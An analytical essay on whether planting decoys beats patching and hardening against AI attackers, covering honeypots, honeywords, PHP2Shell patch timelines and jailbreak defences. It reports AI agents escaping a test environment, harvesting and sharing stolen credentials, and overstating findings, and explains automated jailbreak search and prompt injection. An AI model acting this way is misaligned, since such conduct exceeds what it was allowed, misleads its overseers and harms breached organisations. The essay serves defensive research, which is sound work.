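# Deception as a defence against AI attackers, compared with patching and hardening

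## Patching, hardening and deception, and the case for planting weaknesses

Cyber deception means planting false systems, files, accounts or weaknesses where an intruder is likely to find them. An intruder who touches one may set off an alarm or waste hours on it. In most computer security, defenders instead look for real weaknesses and remove them, or arrange a system so that any one weakness does less damage. Both approaches are decades old, but language models connected to software tools can now carry out most of an intrusion by themselves. Other automated programs use language models to search for ways past the safeguards of AI systems. The term AI attacker covers both. It is an open question how well planted weaknesses work against such attackers, and whether they deserve effort that could go into repair.

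### An agent in a network, and a search against a model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an AI agent attacking ordinary networks. In September 2025 the company found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and keys, and tried these on one internal system after another. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the use of stolen credentials to move deeper into a network.

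The operators also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that did not work. This matters for deception because an attacker with an unreliable list of stolen credentials has to try them, and trying a planted one alerts the defender.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent system broke into part of the production infrastructure of the company, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, in July 2026. It got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads. The agents then harvested cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attacker's action log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was responsible.

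The agents turned out to be running on OpenAI's models. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that they had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a package server and were looking for material to help them solve cybersecurity exercises. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and posted the credentials where other agents could get them.

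In the other situation, the target is an AI model. An attacker may use a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets the model to produce what its safeguards forbid, or prompt injection, which places text where the model will read it and treat it as an instruction. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) describes how attackers automate these attacks. A program writes a batch of prompts and sends them to the target, and a second model, the judge, scores each reply. The program bases the next batch on the prompts that scored best, and at the end a person checks a few of the most promising ones.

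That loop depends on the judge, since nobody can read thousands of replies. A judge can easily recognise a standard refusal, so each refusal gives the search reliable information about what failed. Soosahabi and Namsani propose misdirection, in which a target that detects an attack gives a harmless reply that looks like success. This closely resembles planting a fake key in a network, because both corrupt the attacker's information about what has worked.

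### One leaked key

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. A company runs a web service that stores customer files in the cloud, and a developer has left the key to that storage in a public code repository.

Patching means removing a known flaw. Here the company deletes the key from the repository and cancels it, so that copies already in circulation no longer work. Hardening makes a whole class of attack harder, without anyone having to know which key will leak next. The company lets each key read only one folder, makes it expire after an hour, and refuses connections from outside its own network. Training an AI model to resist hostile prompts is also hardening. Patching and hardening are both forms of prevention, which stops an attack from succeeding. Detection only reveals the attack, so that a person or an automated system can respond. A log monitor that flags the use of a key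 from an unfamiliar address is a form of detection, but not a very good one, because it also flags developers who are travelling.

Once the real key no longer works, the company can leave a fake one, called a canary credential, in its place. The fake key opens nothing and has no legitimate user, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm that needs little interpretation. It is one kind of honeytoken, which is any planted data that serves this purpose. If the fake key instead opens a server full of invented files, that server is a honeypot, a decoy system that an attacker can interact with. A decoy is any fake system, file, account or weakness without a legitimate use. The time an attacker spends on the invented files is called diversion. In a more elaborate arrangement, the company moves a suspected attacker onto a shadow copy, an isolated replica of the real service.

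The patch works even when nobody is monitoring, and it stops anyone who would have used that key. The canary works only if the attacker tries it and somebody responds, but it can expose an attacker who got in through a flaw the company doesn't know about. In the Hugging Face case, if a few of the 14 exposed credentials had been canaries, the agent's check for write access would have raised an alarm on July 10, a day before another step in the attack exposed confidential production data. Cancelling all 14 would have closed that route, though perhaps not for long, because in May agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload had already found six exposed Hugging Face tokens.

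### From honeypots to decoy passwords

In *HOSUS (Honeypot Surveillance System)* (2002), Lance Spitzner, then a security architect at Sun Microsystems, traces the idea to Clifford Stoll's book *The Cuckoo's Egg* and a paper by Bill Cheswick. Cheswick's case began in January 1991, when Dutch hackers tried to break into a system at Bell Labs. Researchers steered them into a sandbox, and the incident lasted five months. Dark Reading's *5 Reasons Every Company Should Have A Honeypot* quotes Cheswick's later complaint: "It was fun to lead him on, but what's the point?" The volunteer Honeynet Project took up the approach around 1999 and commercial products followed, but interest then faded. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, recalls in *Reflections Upon Deception-Based Security Tactics* that organisations balked at the support costs and the risk, and saw little value in the approach.

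A honeypot, in Spitzner's standard definition, is a resource whose value lies in being attacked. Honeypots differ in how much they let an attacker do. A low-interaction honeypot imitates a few services. It takes few resources to run and is fairly safe, but attackers can easily recognize it. A high-interaction honeypot is a real system running real software. It is more convincing, but an intruder who takes it over can use it to attack other systems.

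Spitzner (2002), in *Honeypots*, divided security into prevention, detection and reaction, and judged that honeypots contribute a great deal to detection and very little to prevention. Disabling unneeded services, patching the rest and using strong authentication keep intruders out, and would most likely prevent more attacks than the same effort spent on deception. Spitzner also made an argument that matters more now than it did in 2002. With automated tools and worms there is no person to deceive, and they attack every machine they can reach, so they will hit the real systems as well as the honeypot.

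A year later Spitzner had softened his position. A second paper titled *Honeypots* (2003) describes "sticky" honeypots, which answer on unused network addresses and then hold the connection open without accepting data. This greatly slows a scanning worm, even though a worm has no beliefs to manipulate. AI agents are automated too, but they read what they find and choose their next step accordingly, so a defender can also try to mislead them.

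Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, applied the idea to individual entries in a password file. Websites store passwords as hashes, scrambled values that a thief must reverse by guessing. Juels and Rivest suggested storing $k$ hashes for each user and recommended $k = 20$. One hash belongs to the real password and the other 19 to decoys, called honeywords. A separate, hardened computer, the honeychecker, stores only the position of the real password's hash. When someone logs in with any of the 20 passwords, the main system sends its position to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if the position is wrong.

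A thief who has reversed all 20 hashes and cannot tell the passwords apart has a $1/k$, or 5 percent, chance of picking the real one and a $(k-1)/k$, or 95 percent, chance of getting caught. These figures hold only if the decoys are indistinguishable from the real password, a property that Juels and Rivest call flatness. If the thief also steals the honeychecker's list, the site returns to the security it had before the decoys were added, whereas a high-interaction honeypot that fails can leave a site less secure than it was without one.

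Researchers later planted weaknesses in AI models too. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) dealt with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. The defence trains "trapdoors" into the network, artificial flaws that are easier to find than the natural ones. An attacker's search then tends to settle on a trapdoor and produce an input similar enough to it for the defender to recognise. *Snare* (2026) applies the same idea to language models under automated jailbreak search. Most of the failed attempts against the protected models carried traceable fingerprints.

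Language models have also changed the decoys, since a model can improvise a fake system's replies. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) surveyed these honeypots in *SoK* and found them poorly suited to the usual attackers, because simple scripted bots do not justify the expense and skilled humans notice the flaws. They conclude that the right targets are automated agents, which are sophisticated enough to engage with a honeypot but perhaps not to recognise it and leave.

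### Six premises

The case for planting weaknesses against AI attackers rests on six premises, which can fail separately.

1. Defenders cannot remove every real weakness before an AI attacker finds one.
2. AI attackers take bait.
3. A touched decoy gives a warning that is reliable, and early enough to act on.
4. Deception can divert the attacker from the real target, or disable it.
5. Deception still works when the attacker expects it.
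6. Deception costs less than an equal gain from repair.

Nobody could have patched the weakness in OpenAI's package server in time, because neither the company nor the developer knew of it. Zeltser argues more generally in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* that AI speeds up the discovery of flaws so much that organisations can no longer rely on patching. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) recreates this situation in an experiment, where the defender may read the application's code and probe a test copy but receives no description of the flaw it would need to patch. But faster discovery also helps defenders, who can run the same kind of model on their own source code first. How many real weaknesses remain depends on whether defenders can find and fix them before attackers exploit them.

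A decoy can raise an alarm whenever an attacker touches it, but it diverts the attacker only if they go after it instead of the real system, or at least first and for a long time. Spitzner's worm attacks every decoy on the network and every real target too, so it can be detected but isn't diverted. A high rate of contact with decoys therefore supports the premise that decoys give warning much better than the premise that they divert attackers.

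The reliability of the warning is the least controversial part, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy. In a 2003 paper, Spitzner imagined ten alerts a day instead of ten thousand. It is less clear whether the warning comes early enough, since Anthropic recorded attack activity at several operations per second. Someone must also act on the warning. On June 27, eleven days before its agents began breaking out to the internet, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a sweep of network ports in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the run was not required. That alert did not come from a decoy. An alert from a decoy might have been harder to dismiss, but it would have gone to the same people. As one of its repairs after the break-in, Hugging Face made sure that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any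 day of the week.

For diversion, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, offer a compact model. An attack remains worth continuing as long as

$$U_A = p_A q_A V_A - C_A > 0.$$

Here $V_A$ is what the target is worth to the attacker, $p_A$ is the attacker's estimate of the chance of reaching it, $q_A$ (between 0 and 1) is how authentic and useful the attacker believes the prize to be, and $C_A$ is the cost of the operation. Deception can raise $C_A$ and lower $p_A$ and $q_A$. The defender can either try to wear the attacker out by making the decoy look valuable, so that the attacker keeps spending effort on a worthless target, or try to scare the attacker off by creating doubt.

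The same formula covers repair. Closing the only path to a target reduces the actual chance of success to zero, whatever the attacker believes, while a decoy changes the attacker's belief but leaves the path open. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues concede that deception cannot make an attack too expensive for someone who would spend almost anything to reach the target, and that against such an attacker it delays the attack and yields intelligence.

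An attacker's awareness of decoys can hurt or help the defender. In the HOSUS article Spitzner named discovery of the honeypots by the enemy as the greatest risk, since an attacker who knows where they are can avoid them or feed them false information. But an attacker who knows only that *some* machines are decoys may decide to stay away, as Spitzner argued in 2003. The difference is whether the attacker can tell which machines are decoys. Honeywords are the best example of decoys that remain hard to identify, because a thief who knows the whole scheme still has only a one in twenty chance of picking the real password. Few other decoys have odds stated so precisely. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* does test to some extent whether decoys work on a wary attacker, because its attacker has instructions to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to verify them.

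The usual cost argument for deception compares decoys with doing nothing rather than with patching. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues call spending on deception justified when $C_D < \Delta L_D$, that is, when it costs the defender less than the loss it averts. A decoy can pass this test even if a patch would avert the same loss for less. Spitzner's 2002 objection was about this comparison between decoys and patches.

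### Instead of repair, or as well as repair

These premises can support the strong claim that defenders should plant weaknesses instead of repairing real ones, or the weaker claim that they should do both. A defender who only wants an extra alarm needs decoys that attackers will touch, that give warning in time to act, and that divert few resources from repairs. A defender who leaves a known vulnerability open needs far more, because any attacker the decoys fail to hold can exploit that vulnerability.

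Hardly anyone defends the strong claim outright. *Chaff Bugs* (Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt, 2018) comes closest in print, proposing to add large numbers of bugs to software "rather than eliminating bugs". The added bugs are memory errors that can at worst crash the program, because each overflow either lands on a variable the program never uses or can write only safe values. With thousands of these in place, an attacker who finds a bug has most likely found one of them, and may spend days trying to exploit it. Hu and colleagues aimed the method at automated bug-hunting systems as well as people.

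They acknowledge that injecting bugs does not suit open-source software, or programs that cannot tolerate crashes on malicious input, and they left unsolved the problem of an attacker who learns to tell injected bugs from natural ones. They also do not tell anyone to stop fixing known bugs. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* also presents its trapdoors as an alternative to prevention, but in that case nobody knew how to remove the neural network's natural weaknesses.

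Vendors' language comes close to the strong claim. In The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security firm Horizon3, says that well-placed deception, combined with processes for responding, can make AI attackers "completely obsolete", and calls it the cheapest way to catch them. But he also warns that a capable attacker may recognise the trick, and urges organisations to keep patching and to limit access, so his advice amounts to the weak claim.

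Most other writers openly make the weak claim. Juels and Rivest offered honeywords as a layer of defence, and Soosahabi and Namsani call misdirection complementary. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in guidance covered by TechRadar's *CISA urges business to deploy decoys, lures, and honeypots to catch hackers*, recommends decoys as a complement to Zero Trust, a design in which no user or device is trusted by default. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sees a compelling case for more deception, according to ITPro's *How to use cyber-deception in your security strategy*. The article also quotes a vendor who warns that careless deployment can introduce new vulnerabilities. Zeltser is more favourable towards the technology than Spitzner was in 2002, but shares the worry that defenders' attention is scarce, and suggests adding decoys to projects that already have it.

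Spitzner holds that honeypots add to existing security and replace none of it. O'Reilly's *A Final Caveat*, an extract from Spitzner's book on honeypots, puts patching and disabling unnecessary services first.

In *AgentSnare* (2026), the defender may plant decoys anywhere but must leave the application's vulnerable path unchanged. Setups like this measure the effect of deception when nothing has been repaired. To find out what decoys add to repair, or whether they could replace it, an experiment also needs a hardened arm, meaning a group of systems with the real weakness fixed and no decoys.

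## How far patching and hardening can go against AI attackers

Defenders cannot remove every real weakness before an AI attacker finds one, and the same was true of human attackers long before AI. This favours decoys only if a serious effort to fix weaknesses still leaves some open long enough for an attacker to exploit them.

### From discovery to installation

When disclosure goes well, a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the maintainers, the developers who look after the software. The maintainers write a fix and publish it on an agreed date, with a description of the flaw and a number in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. Every organisation that runs the software must then install the fix on its own machines. Attackers can read the same description and locate the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. A flaw that attackers find before a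 fix exists is called a zero-day.

Published figures for the time from disclosure to the first attack range from nine months to below zero, because they cover different flaws. The security firm Rapid7 followed 43 serious flaws that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026. The average gap was three days, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, and 34 of the flaws needed neither a login nor any action by a user. Google's mean, which includes zero-days, fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The 2025 figure means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch.

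In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) examined 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation. Nearly half took more than a year. The median overstates how long defenders have before a new flaw is exploited, because the catalogue opened only in 2021 and took in many older flaws, and because a flaw can be listed long after it is first attacked. It still shows that attackers keep using old flaws for years, which they can do because so many systems never receive the fix.

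The research firm VulnCheck keeps its own catalogue. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, its median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The share of flaws with signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29 to 23 percent, so it isn't clear that very fast attacks are becoming more common. For the flaws that attackers want most, though, a defender has a few days at best.

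Installation takes much longer than that. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the rating agency found a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for other flaws, based on data from February 2026. Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations in 2025, which CyberScoop covered, put the median at 43 days, up from 32 the year before, and found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue. The security-testing company Synack saw the opposite trend, with its average repair time falling from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Companies that pay for continuous testing are probably not typical, and even 38 days is much longer than Rapid7's three days.

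Defenders also have more patches to install. The US National Vulnerability Database published more than 17,000 new flaws a month in October and November 2026, about four times the 2025 average, according to IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*. Attackers use few of them. VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and could confirm exploitation of 14, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Only 8 percent of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described AI playing a working part, and in the documented cases people still chose the targets. Christiaan Beek, who runs Rapid7's intelligence work, told Pogorelec that the explosion in AI-driven discovery is real but that a matching explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized".

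Confirmed attacks are a lagging measure and exclude intrusions that nobody noticed. Moody's analysts expect high computing costs and restricted access to the best models to be only temporary barriers. They cite an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from an earlier estimate of six to ten.

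### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites, went through this whole sequence in 2026. When a PHP process runs out of memory, the engine jumps to its cleanup routine, even if it was halfway through building a data structure. The cleanup code then treats the unfinished data as valid, and an attacker can exploit this with a suitable web request to take control of the server. In a second flaw, PHP kept using memory it had already released. The two flaws together became known as PHP2Shell.

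The developers had noticed signs of the first problem in 2024, while fixing flaws found by an outside audit. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* has the fullest account of why they did not fix it then. Nobody knew how to attack it, so clearer problems came first. Every proposed fix also risked breaking existing programs, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The Foundation later described the delay as a structural failure.

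On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools, at the Foundation's request. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, a Calif researcher found the first working attack on August 11, and OpenAI's researchers followed the same day. Another firm, Wiz, reported its findings on August 24. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes a Wiz researcher who told WIRED that the bug had survived because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one."

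The fix needed major changes to the engine and came out on October 21, 71 days after Calif's report. Amazon's honeypot network, MadPot, had already recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Nobody knows how the attacker learned of the flaws. Amazon made the finding public only after the patch, too late for an early warning, but organisations could use the date to decide how far back to search their logs.

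Information also leaked on the last day. The flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate on October 20, Calif posted a demonstration video by mistake, and the software company Chainguard released images containing the fix before the agreed time, which let attackers start studying it. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* reconstructs these events hour by hour. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. The Straits Times notes that it is unclear whether the attackers used AI.

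IPinfo then tracked 87,865 live websites to see which installed the fix. On networks where the hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 96 percent of sites reported a fixed version within two days. On cloud servers at Amazon and three other providers, where each owner has to update PHP, 13 percent did so within two days and 23 percent within two weeks. These are minimum figures, because some systems install a fix without changing the version number they report. Most of the cloud sites whose reported version did not change had been out of date before the flaw became public.

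Many other servers had no ready-made update to install. Of about 43 million PHP services that revealed their version to the scanning company Censys, some 24 million ran version 8.1 or older, for which PHP issued no official release, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. (Censys also threw out about 850,000 services as probable honeypots, because they reported version numbers that never existed.)

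Three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, even though tens of millions of servers were vulnerable and attackers had made millions of attempts. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one case where hackers linked to China took control of 25 servers by combining the PHP flaws with another in the Linux kernel.

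Much of this seems to be due to an old form of hardening. Modern operating systems place a program's code and data at random positions in memory each time it starts, so an attack that depends on knowing the positions usually fails. In TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, the researcher Yotam Perkal gives this as part of the reason most public attack programs did not work reliably on real systems, though he did not expect that to last. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits had an unreleased attack that its chief executive said worked against standard configurations with the randomisation switched on.

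The PHP dates allow a rough check of whether the defenders' head start is long enough. The fix took 71 days and Moody's median time for installation is 87 days, for a total of 158 days, or just over five months. Downloadable models trail the best ones by four to seven months. So if defenders get a new model first and start using it the day it appears, the typical system will be patched at about the time when anyone with a downloaded model could find the flaw. Half of all systems will be patched later than that.

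### Repair with AI

The abilities that let AI systems find flaws also let them fix them. The best controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, concluded in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws in large open-source programs without human help. Together, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with people reviewing each one.

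Finding flaws has become cheaper still, for anyone. Researchers at Searchlight Cyber had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol examine the source code of WordPress, the most common system for running websites. In just over ten hours, and for about $25, it found a flaw and built on it to gain full control of the server, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*. A maintainer can run the same kind of search before an attacker does and, unlike the attacker, can then change the code.

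But people still have to check each finding and fix the flaw. Anthropic has reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for scanning important software, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 of them to published CVE entries. The rest may include duplicates, minor flaws and flaws still waiting for a patch. In the PHP case, AI helped to check reports and reproduce attacks, while people judged how serious each flaw was and chose the repair. Since July the PHP security team had also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes how an engineer scanned other PHP projects, produced a reproducible test case for each finding, and left each project's maintainers to decide whether it was a security flaw.

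Patches can also be incomplete. Two days after the PHP release, the project announced a related flaw in fully patched versions. OpenAI has since proposed a standard procedure for such cases, and its first stage includes using the strongest models to look for ways around a new patch (Help Net Security, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, 2026).

None of this does much to speed up installation, which accounts for most of the delay. IPinfo compared several cases and found that servers changed quickly when somebody else did the work, when something was about to stop working at a deadline, or after an attack. Serious flaws in Java and Ruby involved no deadline and no known attack. Two weeks after the fixes came out, almost none of the exposed servers had gone offline, and nobody could tell from outside how many had installed the fix. Owners can have good reasons to hesitate. In November 2026,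 according to the US Director of National Intelligence, patching prevented some systems from restarting during an outage of the National Security Agency's internal network. OpenAI has described a possible future in which the whole internet is scanned continuously, and owners of vulnerable systems are either alerted or have their systems patched for them. It also asks whether governments should sometimes use a vulnerability to get into a system and fix it.

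### What a proof covers

Formal verification can show, within limits, that a program has no flaws left, whereas testing and scanning can only show that flaws exist. An engineer states a property mathematically, such as that a program never reads memory outside the area set aside for it, and proves that the property holds for every permitted input. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. The method used to be so laborious that verifying seL4, a compact operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

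In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before it could complete the proof. This approach makes repair more efficient, because a proof rules out a whole class of flaw in a piece of code at once, including flaws that no attacker has found yet.

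A proof covers only what its theorem states, however. One of the results shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error if they run in a single thread and the input stays below a set size. It does not cover longer inputs or multiple threads. A memory-safe program can also still give a file to the wrong person, and the proof of its safety relies on assumptions about everything outside the verified code, such as the compiler and the hardware. Most important for intrusions by AI agents, a proof about a library cannot prevent somebody from leaving a valid password in a public dataset. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used flaws in code to get in, but they moved onward with credentials they had collected, which worked as designed.

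### Sparse or dense flaws

The value of patching depends on how many flaws there are. Eric Rescorla's 2004 paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found no clear signs that years of bug-hunting were using up the supply of flaws in common software. If that supply is practically endless, fixing one flaw hardly lowers the chance that an attacker finds another, while publishing it endangers everyone who has not installed the patch.

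Dan Geer, a security researcher, later asked whether flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair makes a real difference if they are sparse, but is wasted effort if they are dense. In 2014 Geer proposed that the US government buy newly found flaws at ten times the going price and publish them all, which makes sense only if flaws are sparse. That year Bruce Schneier considered the same question in an essay on whether the National Security Agency should fix the flaws it finds or keep them for its own use, and he favoured fixing them. Evidence on the question was still limited. In 2006, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied the operating system OpenBSD over a period of seven and a half years and found that reports of flaws in its original code became rarer, but slowly.

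A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose defenders have fixed a share $c$ of the flaws in a system, and an attacker independently finds $k$ flaws. Each of these has a chance $c$ of being one that the defenders have already fixed. All $k$ are therefore useless with probability $c^k$, and the chance that at least one still works is

$$P = 1 - c^k.$$

| Share of flaws fixed ($c$) | Attacker finds 1 | Attacker finds 5 | Attacker finds 50 |
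|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 92% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

Against an attacker who has found five flaws, fixing the first half of all flaws lowers the risk only from 100 to 97 percent, while raising the share fixed from 80 to 99 percent lowers it from 67 to 5 percent. Geer's pessimism about dense flaws is therefore right for a defender who can fix only a modest share of them, but wrong for one who can fix nearly all. Few defenders could hope to do that before AI, but some now can, at least in their own code. However, the number of flaws the attacker finds, $k$, also grows. When the share fixed, $c$, is close to 1, the risk is roughly $k(1-c)$, so an attacker who finds ten times as many flaws cancels out a tenfold cut in those that remain.

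The risks in the table depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Calif and OpenAI found the same cause in PHP on the same day, which suggests that people with similar models find similar flaws. If attackers also use similar models, a defender who searches first will have fixed more of the flaws they find than $c$ suggests, and the risk is lower than in the table. An attacker with a better model will tend to find the very flaws the defender missed, so the risk is higher.

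Whether flaws are sparse may therefore depend on who is looking. The security expert Jake Williams told WIRED that more old bugs would surface but that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit." That may be right for any one generation of models, but less than a month after the emergency patch, the next PHP release fixed 18 numbered vulnerabilities and more than 100 other bugs, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. Its list includes the two October flaws, but several of the others are new and critical, so PHP does not seem close to running out of flaws.

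The share $c$ must also count only the fixes that are actually running. For a customer of a good hosting company, $c$ is close to the share of flaws that the maintainers have fixed. But on a forgotten cloud server, $c$ stays near zero for recent flaws, however many AI finds and repairs upstream, so any competent attacker gets in.

The model treats hardening separately from patching. Suppose that hardening defeats nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise work, as memory randomisation may have done for a while with PHP. With 80 percent of flaws fixed, each flaw the attacker finds works with probability $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, and the risk from five of them drops from 67 to about 10 percent. To get the same result from patching alone, the defender would have to fix 98 percent of flaws. Cloudflare, which sells protective architecture, argues along these lines that the architecture around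 a vulnerability matters more than the speed of the patch. The arithmetic supports this as long as the hardening works, but an attacker with a reliable way around the randomisation defeats it for all five flaws at once.

Owners can also harden a system by taking it off the internet. After attackers tampered with refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026, owners of the affected make of control panel took their panels offline rather than updating them, and the number that anyone could reach over the internet fell from 1,324 to 131 in about a month.

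### Hardening an AI model

When the target is itself an AI model, repair works differently. Once the PHP developers understood their flaw, they could change the lines that caused it and send every user the same correction. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that training has adjusted together, and nobody can identify the ones that make it comply with one particular phrasing of a forbidden request. Developers can train the model to refuse that phrasing, but it may still comply with a paraphrase, and it may start refusing innocent requests that look similar.

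Prompt injection also works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the web page it is supposed to summarise as one stream of text, and relies only on its training to decide which to obey. Databases had a comparable problem, in which text that a user typed into a form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data through separate channels. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely, because language models lack this separation.

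Developers harden models in several ways. In adversarial training, they attack the model themselves and train it on the attacks that succeeded. Formally, they look for weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss $L$ (a measure of how wrong the response is) under the worst attack on each input:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big) \right].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ the correct response, $f_\theta$ the model, and $A(x)$ the set of altered inputs that an attacker might send. For images, researchers can define $A(x)$ precisely, for example as every picture that differs from the original by at most a tiny amount per pixel. For language, nobody can list all the ways to disguise a request. Developers therefore train against the attacks they know, and testing can't guarantee that the model will resist the others.

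Classifiers, a second line of defence, are separate models that read the incoming prompt, the outgoing reply or both, and block what looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first published system of this kind cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 percent. Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public, and four participants got through all eight levels.

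Most published defences have done worse than their inventors reported. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported that almost no attack succeeded against most of them, but had mainly tested them with fixed collections of known attacks. The new tests used adaptive attackers, who know how the defence works and adjust to it. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12, and human testers in a competition with over 500 participants beat all of them. The defences were research prototypes, each tested largely on its own, and the attackers had generous budgets, though an automated attacker outside a study can have one too.

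Deployed systems combine several layers of defence, and the best have become much harder to break. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests, in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, however, the expert time needed to find one had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of organised attack on a successor to its classifiers had exposed one serious gap but no universal jailbreak. The new system wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. These results come from narrow fields where developers have concentrated their effort, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of misuse or about agents that constantly read untrusted text.

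The formula for software flaws also shows why a defender's high success rate can mislead. If a safeguard stops 99 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 percent. A search program does better than independent guessing because it learns from each refusal. Misdirection is meant to make this feedback unreliable. A company can keep the number of attempts well below 100 by suspending accounts after a few blocked attempts, unless the attacker has many accounts.

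Training and filtering let some attacks through, so a third approach limits what injected text can do when it fools the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, in which one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted emails or web pages, but it has no tools and cannot change the program. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks this against a policy before taking any action. If a hostile email contains an order to forward the user's files to a stranger, the system treats the order as data, and the policy blocks any step that would send private files to an address taken from that email.

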